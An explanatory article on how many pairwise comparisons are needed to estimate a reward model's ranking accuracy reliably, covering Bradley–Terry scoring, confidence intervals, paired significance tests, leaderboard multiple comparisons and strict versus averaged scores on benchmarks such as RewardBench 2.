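# How many comparisons are needed to trust a reward model's ranking of responses

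## Reward models, orderings and the comparisons that test them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of language models use these scores when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, as with the tone of a condolence letter or the usefulness of a summary. Scoring several responses to the same prompt puts them in order. Researchers test that order against a reference ordering of the same responses, which they treat as correct because it comes from human judges, an automatic checker or a stronger model. Each comparison in the test pairs a response that ranks higher in the reference ordering (the chosen response) with one that ranks lower (the rejected response). Researchers then count how often the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score.

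Ordinary sampling theory, which also applies to opinion polls, partly determines how many comparisons are needed to trust a reward model's ranking. But responses to the same prompt have more in common than strangers in a poll do, and some of the labels are wrong.

### From a language model to a score

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small linear layer to a language model (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The layer converts the network's internal state at the end of a response into a single number, the response's score. A labeller, who may be a person or another language model, compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training on these pairs raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

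Some developers sample the rejected responses from the policy, the language model that produces the responses and may later be trained using the scores. Others use an earlier version of the policy, a generator built to mislead, or human writers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this choice determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. Pairing a good answer with gibberish gives little information about how a good answer differs from a slightly better one.

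The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, long before anyone applied it to text. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, a later review, lists food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the main fields of application for comparisons of this kind. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge picks A is

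$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 1.1, and the formula gives a 75% chance that a judge picks A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the labeller's choice. If the labeller picked A, this pair adds 0.29 to the loss. If the labeller picked B, it adds 1.39, and the next training step pulls the two scores closer.

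The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the probability at 75%. Both responses in a training pair also answer the same prompt, so training doesn't set a common level for scores across prompts. A sonnet that scores 3.0 is not necessarily better than a proof that scores 2.0, which is why tests compare responses to the same prompt.

In the classical use of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistician estimates a separate strength for each item, such as a football team, from its matches. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that a reward model instead uses one network to score all responses to all prompts. It can therefore score responses that no labeller has ever compared, which is why people use one and also why somebody has to check its scores on new responses.

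Reward models are usually trained with the Bradley–Terry method, but they can also be trained by regression, in which the network learns to reproduce numerical ratings. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the two methods on the same underlying responses, with a different style of annotation for each, and the regression models performed much better. The same test of ordering works for both, because it uses only which of two scores is higher.

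### What developers do with the scores

In best-of-N sampling, the policy produces N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) drew 16 responses per prompt from one policy and, for each of 113 reward models, kept the response with the highest score. The user sees only the top-ranked response, so a mistake about the order of the ninth and tenth does not affect the answer they get.

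The other main use is reinforcement learning, where the scores do change the policy. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the standard objective as the policy's average score minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In reinforcement learning, the sizes of the score differences matter as well as the order of the responses, and the responses that need scoring change during training.

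### The quantity that a test estimates

Draw a prompt at random, then draw two responses to it, and check whether the reward model and the reference ordering agree on which is better. The probability that they agree is the reward model's true accuracy. In symbols, with $r$ for the reward model's score, $r^*$ for the true quality behind the reference ordering and $D_x$ for the distribution from which the pairs for prompt $x$ come, Razin and colleagues define it, up to notation, as

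$$a = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim D_x}\,\mathbf{1}\big\{\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\big\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the two orders agree and 0 otherwise. Nobody can compute $a$ exactly, since that would take every prompt and every pair, so a test computes the same average over a sample. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, established the usual format with RewardBench, whose four core sections hold 2,985 items. Each item is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen one scores higher. Random scores would win half the items on average.

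Measured accuracy depends heavily on the distribution $D_x$. ArmoRM, which ranked first on RewardBench in that 2024 paper, scored 96.9% on the ordinary chat items and 76.8% on the hard ones, which include trick questions and responses that differ only subtly. In *Cheems*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop between benchmarks. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 93.8% on RewardBench and about 75% on their own human-labelled set of Chinese prompts. An accuracy figure is therefore specific to a comparison set, meaning the prompts and responses from which the test's comparisons come.

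### Four scores from one prompt

Several common statistics summarise the same scores differently. For example, suppose one prompt has four responses whose reference ordering is A, B, C, D from best to worst. Reward model 1 swaps only A and B, and reward model 2 swaps only C and D.

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of A, B, C, D | 1.3, 2.1, 0.4, −0.6 | 2.1, 1.3, −0.6, 0.4 |
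| Pairwise accuracy, all six pairs | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Strict score, A against B, C and D | 0 | 1 |
| Averaged score, A against B, C and D | 2/3 | 1 |
| Averaged score, A and B against C and D | 1 | 1 |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of chosen–rejected pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. A full reference ordering of four responses yields six such pairs, and each reward model orders five of them correctly.

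The strict score is used in tests that compare one chosen response with several rejected ones. An item counts as correct only if the reward model scores the chosen response above all the rejected ones, so the strict score is 0 or 1 for a single prompt and the share of correct items over many prompts. With three rejected responses, the format Malik and colleagues used for most of RewardBench 2, random scoring would get a quarter of items correct.

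The averaged score gives partial credit by computing the pairwise accuracy over each prompt's chosen–rejected pairs and then averaging over prompts. When A is the only chosen response, reward model 1 gets 2/3, because it scores A above C and D but below B. If A and B are both labeled good and C and D bad, the same four scores get full credit, because the test doesn't compare responses within the good group. The averaged score weights every prompt equally, so it can differ from a pairwise accuracy pooled over all pairs, in which a prompt with 36 pairs counts 36 times as much as a prompt with one.

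Kendall's tau is the oldest of these measures. Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, proposed it for comparing two rankings of the same objects. The formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* amounts to the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. Within a prompt without ties, a share $a$ of the pairs agree and a share $1-a$ disagree, so

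$$\tau = a-(1-a) = 2a-1$$

For either reward model in the table, tau is 2 × 5/6 − 1, or 0.67. A perfect order has a tau of 1, a reversed order −1, and a random order 0 on average. When there are no ties, tau is a linear function of accuracy, so it adds no information about the ordering. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) computed both measures on five responses per prompt, using a variant of tau that allows for ties, and checked how well each correlated with the quality later achieved by best-of-N sampling. The rank correlations were 0.665 for tau and 0.656 for accuracy, about as close as expected for two nearly equivalent measures.

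A reward model's measured accuracy drops sharply under stricter scoring rules. For CheemsBench, the test set in *Cheems*, Wen and colleagues report both pairwise accuracy and an "exact match" rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model gets every pair right. On prompts from public datasets, their own reward model reached 85.7% pairwise accuracy and 50.8% exact match, with both figures calculated from the same scores of the same responses.

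### Why comparisons are scarce

A reward model needs only one score per response to order every pair. Four scores order the six pairs among four responses, and a hundred scores order 4,950 pairs. These orderings can't contradict one another because they all follow from the same ranking by score. Language models that judge two responses at a time, without scoring each one separately, don't guarantee this consistency. When Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o compare every pair of responses for a training set, its judgments could form cycles, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

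The supply of comparisons is also limited because people have to label the reference ordering. For CheemsBench, annotators working independently made five judgements per prompt, each covering three of the prompt's five responses. An algorithm then looked for circular preferences in the results and treated the responses involved as tied. The 2,492 prompts required 12,460 judgements, which yielded 17,600 comparisons, about seven of the ten possible per prompt. Labellers also make errors, so not all of these comparisons are correct.

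The other limit is the number of prompts, and scoring more responses per prompt does not remove it. A reward model that orders every pair correctly on half of all prompts and does no better than chance on the other half has a true accuracy of 75%. A tester who draws ten prompts with 100 perfectly labeled responses each has 49,500 comparisons. The accuracy estimate will still typically miss by about 8 percentage points, because it depends on how many of the ten prompts come from the half that the model orders correctly.

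Developers ran into the same dependence when they trained reward models. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. According to Lambert, the reward model overfit when the developers shuffled those pairs into the training data as if they were unrelated, so they had to group the pairs by prompt.

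### Three meanings of trust

One goal may be to estimate the reward model's accuracy within a margin. For example, if the model gets 78% of the sampled comparisons right, we might want to be confident that its accuracy across the population of prompts and pairs that the sample represents is between 75% and 81%. More comparisons narrow that range, as long as they add new prompts.

Often the task is to choose between two reward models, which depends on the difference between their accuracies. Having both models score the same responses removes some of the noise, but the differences are often small. On Malik and colleagues' leaderboard for RewardBench 2, a test with 1,865 prompts, five neighbouring entries score between 75.8 and 76.7. A sample large enough to estimate each model's accuracy for most purposes may be far too small to rank those five.

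Trusting a reward model can also mean expecting good results when it is used, which comparisons alone cannot guarantee, however many there are. In 2024 experiments, Wen and colleagues optimised policies against reward models of similar accuracy and got policies of quite different quality. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model with perfect accuracy can still make reinforcement learning arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. Results also depend on how the reward model is used. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-N sampling, but in reinforcement learning some of the top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all when they and the policy came from different starting models.

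## How many pairs fix an accuracy figure or separate two reward models

A reward model that orders 80% of the pairs in one sample correctly might get 78% or 83% on the next. This variation depends mainly on the number of pairs. The simplest formulas for how many pairs are needed assume that the pairs are independent and the labels are correct. In practice, pairs that share a prompt aren't independent and some labels are wrong, so the formulas give a minimum.

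### The margin around one accuracy

Give each pair a 1 if the reward model scores the chosen response higher and a 0 if it doesn't. With a true accuracy of $a$, the outcome lies $1-a$ above its mean with probability $a$, and $a$ below its mean with probability $1-a$. The variance of one outcome is therefore

$$a(1-a)^2+(1-a)a^2=a(1-a)$$

The variances of $n$ independent outcomes add up to $n\,a(1-a)$. Measured accuracy is the sum of the outcomes divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the standard error:

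$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

In large samples, the measured accuracy follows a bell curve around the true accuracy (the central limit theorem), and about 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin is $1.96\times0.4/\sqrt n$, or $0.784/\sqrt n$. A margin of 5 points requires about 250 independent pairs, a margin of 2 points about 1,540, and a margin of 1 point about 6,150. More accurate reward models need fewer pairs. At 90% accuracy, a margin of 2 points requires about 860.

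Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged developers to report this standard error beside every test score of a language model. The advice treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The standard error describes how much the accuracy could differ on other prompts of the same kind, so someone who cares only about the prompts in one test has no sampling error to report.

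The formula needs the true accuracy $a$, which nobody knows, so people put the measured accuracy in its place. That works badly in small samples. If a reward model orders 20 pairs out of 20 correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester now knew that the model never errs. In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed a better interval. It consists of every true accuracy $a$ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured accuracy $\hat a$. Solving that condition for $a$ gives the two ends of the interval:

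$$\frac{\hat a+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

For 20 out of 20 pairs ranked correctly, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 40 out of 50, it runs from 67.0% to 88.8%, while the simple formula gives 68.9% to 91.1%. With 1,540 pairs, the two intervals differ by less than 0.1 percentage points.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) objected to applying Miller's advice to small tests. They drew true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100%, simulated 200 test results for each accuracy at each of several test sizes, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, were also too narrow. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals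 with a uniform prior over accuracies both came close to 95%.

This error is modest at 100 questions and grows as the test shrinks. Bowyer and colleagues accept the simple formula for tests with thousands of questions. More importantly, they point out that large tests often consist of small sub-tasks, which need their own intervals. This applies to reward models because most of their tests report a score for each domain. The Wilson interval takes one line of code and is no worse in large samples, so there is little reason to use another interval for a single accuracy. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of what language models know about medical scanners, reports Wilson intervals throughout.

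A tester who wants a guarantee with no approximation at all can use an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For independent outcomes between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution,

$$P\big(|\hat a-a|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $n$ gives $n=\ln(40)/(2t^2)$, or $1.84/t^2$.

| 95% margin | Binomial, accuracy 80% | Binomial, accuracy 50% | Hoeffding, any accuracy |
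|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | 380 | 740 |
| 2 points | 1,540 | 2,400 | 4,600 |
| 1 point | 6,150 | 9,600 | 18,400 |

Hoeffding's bound requires three times as many pairs as the binomial formula at 80% accuracy. Part of the excess arises because the bound has to hold at 50% accuracy, where outcomes vary most, and this alone raises the number for a 2-point margin from 1,540 to 2,400. The rest comes from guaranteeing the margin at every sample size. The bound also covers partial credit, such as the averaged score, whose variance a tester may not know in advance, but it requires more pairs than routine reporting needs.

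Published error bars are often too narrow. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. With errors that size, actually achieving the reported margin of error would take roughly three to six times as many questions.

### Two reward models on the same pairs

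Suppose reward models A and B score the same $n$ pairs. On most pairs, both models are right or both are wrong. The difference between their accuracies comes entirely from the discordant pairs, on which exactly one model is right. If A alone is right on $n_A$ pairs and B alone on $n_B$, A's accuracy minus B's is $(n_A-n_B)/n$.

The psychologist Quinn McNemar built a test on this in 1947. If A and B are equally accurate, each discordant pair is like the toss of a fair coin, and a lopsided split is evidence that they are not. The test statistic is

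$$\chi^2=\frac{(n_A-n_B)^2}{n_A+n_B}$$

and a value above 3.84 counts as significant at the 5% level. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgements about advertising in chatbot answers, uses a common variant that subtracts 1 from the size of $n_A-n_B$ before squaring it, because counts can change only in whole steps. When discordant pairs are few, the exact coin-toss probabilities are safer, and *MRI-Eval* switches to them below 25.

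Those exact probabilities also show that a lead of fewer than six items can never be significant at the 5% level, however large the test. The two-sided probability that every toss lands the same way is 6.25% for five tosses and 3.1% for six.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models predict the preferences of individual users. On its 1,074 pairs about society and culture, Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.51% (811 pairs correct) and a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model scored 74.95% (805 correct). This six-pair lead could be significant only if InternLM2 was never right on a pair that Gemini got wrong, which is very unlikely because each model got about a quarter of the pairs wrong. On the 989 lifestyle pairs, six of the models tested scored between 70.1% and 71.7%, each with a margin of error of about 2.8 points.

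Planning a comparison takes one more quantity, the disagreement rate $d$, which is the share of pairs that are discordant. On each pair, A's result minus B's is 1, −1 or 0. Its mean is the true gap $\delta$ and the mean of its square is $d$, so its variance is $d-\delta^2$. A test has 80% power if it detects the gap in 80% of samples. For that, the true gap has to be $1.96+0.84=2.80$ standard errors from zero, since the measured gap then exceeds 1.96 standard errors four times out of five. Hence

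$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

If the two models' errors were independent, at accuracies of 81% and 79%, they would disagree on $0.81\times0.21+0.19\times0.79$, or 32%, of the pairs.

| True gap | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 1,000 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 | 6,300 |
| 1 point | 7,800 | 16,000 | 25,000 |

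If two reward models are tested on 2,000 pairs and disagree on 10% of them, there are 200 discordant pairs, which a 2-point accuracy gap typically leaves split 120 to 80. McNemar's statistic is then 40²/200, or 8, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the models disagree on 20% of the pairs, the 400 discordant pairs typically split 220 to 180. The lead is still 40 pairs, but the statistic falls to 4, and the chance of detecting the gap is only about one in two.

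Disagreement rates vary, and few papers report them. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gives enough detail to work one out for ordinary language models. It compares six models, each with six or seven billion parameters, on 1,497 multiple-choice questions. The paired standard error of a difference was 1.28 points, which implies that two models typically disagreed on about a quarter of the questions. Treating the same results as separate samples gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so reaching the same precision without pairing would take over 50% more questions.

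In Miller's planning example, detecting a 3-point gap at 80% power takes about 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. The example assumes a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the two models' scores, which corresponds to a disagreement rate of about 11% on right-or-wrong items. The 1,000-question minimum therefore suits similar models and gaps of 3 points or more. Under the same assumption, a 2-point gap takes 2,180 questions. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for these calculations, defaults to a formula that treats the two models' results as separate samples, so it gives numbers like those in the right-hand column of the table. A simulation option lets the user specify how much of the difficulty the two models share.

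Unlike a conventional reward model, a language model that writes out its verdict may score the same response differently each time, and this random variation adds to the error. Averaging repeated judgements reduces it. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further repeats would gain little, because most of the remaining error comes from which questions are in the test.

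### The margin on a RewardBench 2 score

Malik and colleagues score RewardBench 2 by averaging six domain scores with equal weight, although the largest domain has almost five times as many prompts as the smallest. The margin of error may therefore be wider than the benchmark's total of 1,865 prompts would suggest, which is well under 2 points. Their table of scores has no error bars, but these can be estimated from the domain sizes. The estimate here is for the top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, whose average is 84.1.

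| Domain | Prompts | Score | 95% margin | Share of the average's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | ±3.2 | 6% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3 | ±7.3 | 33% |
| Math | 183 | 77.6 | ±6.0 | 23% |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | ±1.7 | 2% |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | ±1.1 | 1% |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | ±7.6 | 35% |

Five of the domains use the strict score, which is right or wrong for each prompt, so the binomial formula applies. The ties domain consists of questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score depends both on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one and on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. The table approximates this score as a plain accuracy on 102 prompts. Scores with partial credit vary less than right-or-wrong scores with the same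 average, so the ties margin is probably somewhat too wide.

The variance of the six-domain average is the sum of the domains' variances divided by 36:

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{36}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k}$$

For the Skywork model this gives a standard error of 1.08 points and a 95% margin of 2.1 points, the same as about 1,140 equally weighted, independent items would give. The two smallest domains, instruction following and ties, hold 14% of the prompts but account for 69% of the variance. Doubling them would take 262 new prompts and reduce the margin from 2.12 to 1.7 points. Factuality, safety and focus together account for 9% of the variance, and doubling their 1,420 prompts would reduce the margin only to 2.07 points.

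Equal weighting is defensible, since a developer may care as much about following exact instructions as about factual accuracy, however many prompts each domain has. But it lets a small number of prompts decide the order at the top. LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, a language-model judge from Contextual AI, is second with 82.1. On instruction following, the Skywork model scored 66.3 and LMUnit 54.4, a difference of 19 prompts. Divided by six, those 11.9 points add 2.0 points to the Skywork model's average, which is nearly all of its lead. The differences in the other five domains, including LMUnit's 8.9-point lead on ties, nearly cancel.

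The models' averages differ by 2.0 points, with a margin of error of 3.0 if their results are treated as separate samples, so the order could easily be reversed. The lead would be significant in a paired test only if the two models' results on individual prompts had a correlation above about 0.5. This can be checked directly for many models, because item-by-item results on Malik and colleagues' test are public for 188 models and 1,824 items. The five models scoring between 75.8 and 76.7 are too close to rank. Detecting a 0.9-point gap between two of them would take about 10,000 equally weighted items if they disagreed on 10% of items, and 19,000 if they disagreed on 20%.

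The published scores are still in use. *Skill-RM* (2026), from June, includes a comparison in which the same Skywork model still had the highest RewardBench 2 score of the conventional reward models, at 84.1. Newer methods have produced both clear and inconclusive gaps on the 160 instruction-following prompts. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a method that learns written grading criteria, scored 81.9 there against 64.1 for a Skywork model. That 17.8-point gap is far beyond chance, even without pairing. *BiArbiter* (2026), from November, reports that its 4-billion-parameter model surpasses Claude Opus 4 in the same domain, by 44.38 to 41.9. The difference is four prompts (71 against 67), which is below the minimum of six, so it can't be significant whatever the pattern of results.

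Averages from different papers may not cover the same prompts. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the ties domain and sets aside 100 prompts from each of the other domains for developing its method. This leaves only 60 instruction-following prompts for the test, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of almost 13 points. Leaving out ties also increases the Skywork model's lead over LMUnit from 2.0 points to 4.2.

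### Many models on one leaderboard

At a 5% significance level, a test comparing two equally good models will wrongly separate them one time in twenty. Leaderboards allow many such comparisons. The table of top models in the RewardBench 2 paper has 21 entries, which gives 210 possible comparisons. If all 21 models were equally good, about ten of these would still look significant on average.

Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs for a difference. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair looked significantly different. Six independent tests would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time. The simulated rate is lower because the tests overlap, with each model appearing in three of them.

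The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons, and it brought the simulated rate down to 4%. Holm's procedure gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. With the six real language models, five of the 15 comparisons looked significant before correction, and three remained significant under either correction. Of those three, the one between Mistral-7B and Yi-6B narrowly missed significance when Mandujano Reyes used a different, equally defensible statistical model.

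Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of items needed. With 210 comparisons between models, the Bonferroni correction lowers the p-value threshold to 0.00024, so a difference has to exceed 3.67 standard errors instead of 1.96. Keeping 80% power then takes 2.6 times as many items. If two models disagree on 10% of items, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 5,100 items instead of 2,000. Someone who decided in advance to compare just two models doesn't need this correction, but someone who picked an interesting pair after seeing the leaderboard does. This is why *evalci* applies it across all pairs of models, not only those the user reports.

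*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) gives each model a confidence interval for its rank. If three of 21 models are significantly better than a given one and ten are significantly worse, its interval runs from 4 to 11. A simultaneous version covers the true ranks of all models at once with 95% probability, so it stays valid when a reader picks out a few models after seeing the results, but its intervals are wider. The paper also tests an indifference margin of 2 points, below which differences don't count. With this margin, several intervals that had been clearly separate overlapped. Such a margin is often more useful to a developer choosing a reward model, since a proven lead of half a point may not be worth a slower model.

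The top model on a leaderboard ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the sampled prompts happened to suit it, so its measured score tends to be too high. If 21 equally good models had independent errors with a standard error of 1.08 points, the best measured score would exceed the true one by about 2 points on average. The excess is smaller on a real leaderboard, where all models are tested on the same prompts and so share much of their error. Scoring the top model again on a fresh set of prompts removes the excess.

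### Labelling only the disagreements

Only discordant pairs, those that two reward models order in opposite ways, determine which model is more accurate, because exactly one model is right on each of them. A tester can find these pairs without any labels. Since scoring a pair costs much less than labelling it, the tester can score a large pool with both models and send only the disagreements to the judges.

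Say the models disagree on 10% of the pool. The tester draws 200 of those pairs at random, and the judges side with model A on 60% of them. A's lead over the whole pool is then

$$0.10\times(0.60-0.40)=0.02$$

or 2 points. The 200 labels do the work of 2,000. They say nothing about how accurate either model is, because both might be right or wrong together on the other 90% of the pool. That takes a separate random sample from all the pairs.

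Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, published in January, went further and selected the most extreme disagreements. They took 1,000 prompts with five responses each and scored all the responses with ten reward models. To put the scores on a common scale, they set each model's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1. For each two reward models A and B they then looked for the pairs of responses $y, y'$ with the largest discrepancy

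$$\Big|\big[s_A(y)-s_A(y')\big]-\big[s_B(y)-s_B(y')\big]\Big|$$

and kept the top ten. Ten reward models make 45 such match-ups and therefore 450 pairs of responses, where labelling every pair would have taken 10,000 judgements. Claude Sonnet 4 served as the judge. On a subset of 200 pairs it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model turned the wins into a ranking.

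The ranking stayed almost the same over five runs with fresh prompts and responses, while rankings from the same number of randomly selected pairs varied much more. Even five pairs per match-up gave nearly the same order as 100. The saving depends on the number of models. Each new reward model needs ten pairs for its match-up with every other model, whereas a labelled random sample can be reused for any number of models. Beyond about 45 reward models, the method would need more than the 10,000 judgements it was meant to avoid, unless many match-ups selected the same pairs.

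The resulting percentages measure how often each model agrees with the judge on pairs selected for disagreement between models, not how accurate it is overall. When two models order a pair oppositely, only one can agree with the judge, so the rates have to average about 50% however good the models are. The ten published rates average 49.9%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, came last of the ten, agreeing with the judge on 24.9% of its selected pairs. If a model loses three quarters of its disagreements with a rival and they disagree on 10% of all pairs, it is 5 points less accurate than that rival and could still be right 80% of the time.

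It is less clear whether even the order of the models carries over to ordinary pairs. Luo and colleagues interpret the reshuffling as a sign that fixed tests overstate how well some reward models cope with new prompts. They may be right, but the selection rule could also produce some of the reshuffling. A single extreme score squeezes a model's other scores close together on the 0-to-1 scale. The largest discrepancies with another model then occur mostly on pairs where the other model is most confident, and a decent model tends to be right on those pairs. Judging a random sample of the same models' disagreements would expose this bias, but repeating the experiment with other prompts would not, because the bias would recur in every run.

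## What changes when one good response is set against many bad ones

Best-of-N sampling returns only the highest-scoring response, so a good response that outscores two of its three rivals never reaches the user, although the averaged score gives it two thirds of a point. Several tests since 2024 instead use a strict score, which gives credit only if the chosen response outscores all K rejected ones. The strict score can't exceed the averaged score on the same responses. The gap between them is smaller when a reward model's errors are concentrated on a few prompts than when they are spread over many.

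### The strict score as an average

Take one prompt and one chosen response with score $s$. Let $F$ be the distribution of the scores that the reward model gives to rejected responses to that prompt, so that $F(s)$ is the share of them scoring below $s$. If the tester draws K rejected responses independently, each one falls below $s$ with probability $F(s)$, and all K do with probability $F(s)^K$. Averaging over prompts and chosen responses gives the strict score:

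$$S_K=\mathbb{E}\big[F(s)^K\big]$$

With K = 1, this is pairwise accuracy, $a=\mathbb{E}[F(s)]$.

If scores are unrelated to quality, the chosen response is equally likely to land in any of the K + 1 places, so it comes first with probability $1/(K+1)$. The formula gives the same result, because $F(s)$ is then uniform between 0 and 1, and the average of $u^K$ over that range is $1/(K+1)$. Chance accuracy is therefore 50% for pairs, 25% against three rejected responses and 10% against nine.

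The K comparisons in an item share a prompt and a chosen response, so they are not independent, and raising pairwise accuracy to the power K usually underestimates how often the chosen response wins all of them. A chosen response that has beaten one rival probably has a high score, which makes it more likely to beat the next. With random scores, for example, a chosen response beats all three rivals 25% of the time, whereas 50% cubed is 12.5%. In general, Jensen's inequality gives $S_K\ge a^K$ because $u^K$ is convex, with equality only if $F(s)$ is the same for every prompt and every chosen response.

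Bell curves give a concrete case. Suppose that the scores of rejected responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that those of chosen responses have the same spread around a mean of $d$. The difference between a chosen and a rejected score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so

$$a=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad S_K=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^K\,dx$$

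where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. A pairwise accuracy of 80% requires $d=1.19$. Evaluating the integral gives a strict score of 61% for K = 3 and 40% for K = 9, the number of rejected solutions per problem in RewardMATH, a mathematics test. If the comparisons were independent, the figures would be 51% and 13%. The chosen response beats its first rival 80% of the time. Having done so, it beats a second 86% of the time, and having beaten both it beats a third 89% of the time. The product of the three is 61%.

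| Pairwise accuracy | K = 3, independent | K = 3, normal scores | K = 3, limits | K = 9, independent | K = 9, normal scores | K = 9, limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% | 0–50% | 0.2% | 10% | 0–50% |
| 70% | 34% | 47% | 10–70% | 4% | 26% | 0–70% |
| 80% | 51% | 61% | 40–80% | 13% | 40% | 0–80% |
| 90% | 73% | 78% | 70–90% | 39% | 61% | 10–90% |

The limits hold for any distribution of scores. The upper limit is pairwise accuracy, because a chosen response that scores higher than every rejected response also scores higher than any single one. A reward model with 80% pairwise accuracy reaches this limit if it scores the chosen response above every rejected one on 80% of prompts and below every one on the rest.

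The lower limit comes from counting errors. At 80% accuracy, an item with three rejected responses contains 0.6 errors on average. The strict score is lowest when no two errors fall in the same item, because then 60% of items contain an error and 40% survive. In general

$$\max\big(0,\;1-K(1-a)\big)\;\le\;S_K\;\le\;a$$

With nine rejected responses the average is 1.8 errors per item, enough to spoil every item, so the lower limit is zero.

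Scores below $a^K$ can't arise on average if the tester draws the rejected responses independently from one pool, but they can if the tester deliberately chooses the mix for each item. Suppose every item contains two easy rejected responses and one hard one. A reward model that always ranks the good response above the easy ones, and above the hard one 40% of the time, has an averaged score of 80% and a strict score of 40%, which is the lower limit. Test designers do mix their rejected responses. For the factuality items of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used both ordinary responses and responses from a model instructed to include subtle errors.

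### A check on real reward models

Few tests report both scores on the same items, but *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) does so for 24 reward models. It tests whether a reward model adapts to what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in very different styles, then wrote a prompt for each response that makes that response the best fit. In one task, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone drafting legal documents, while a long, chatty one suits a workshop for teenagers. Adding two paraphrases of every prompt gives 13,164 prompts, each with one chosen and three rejected responses.

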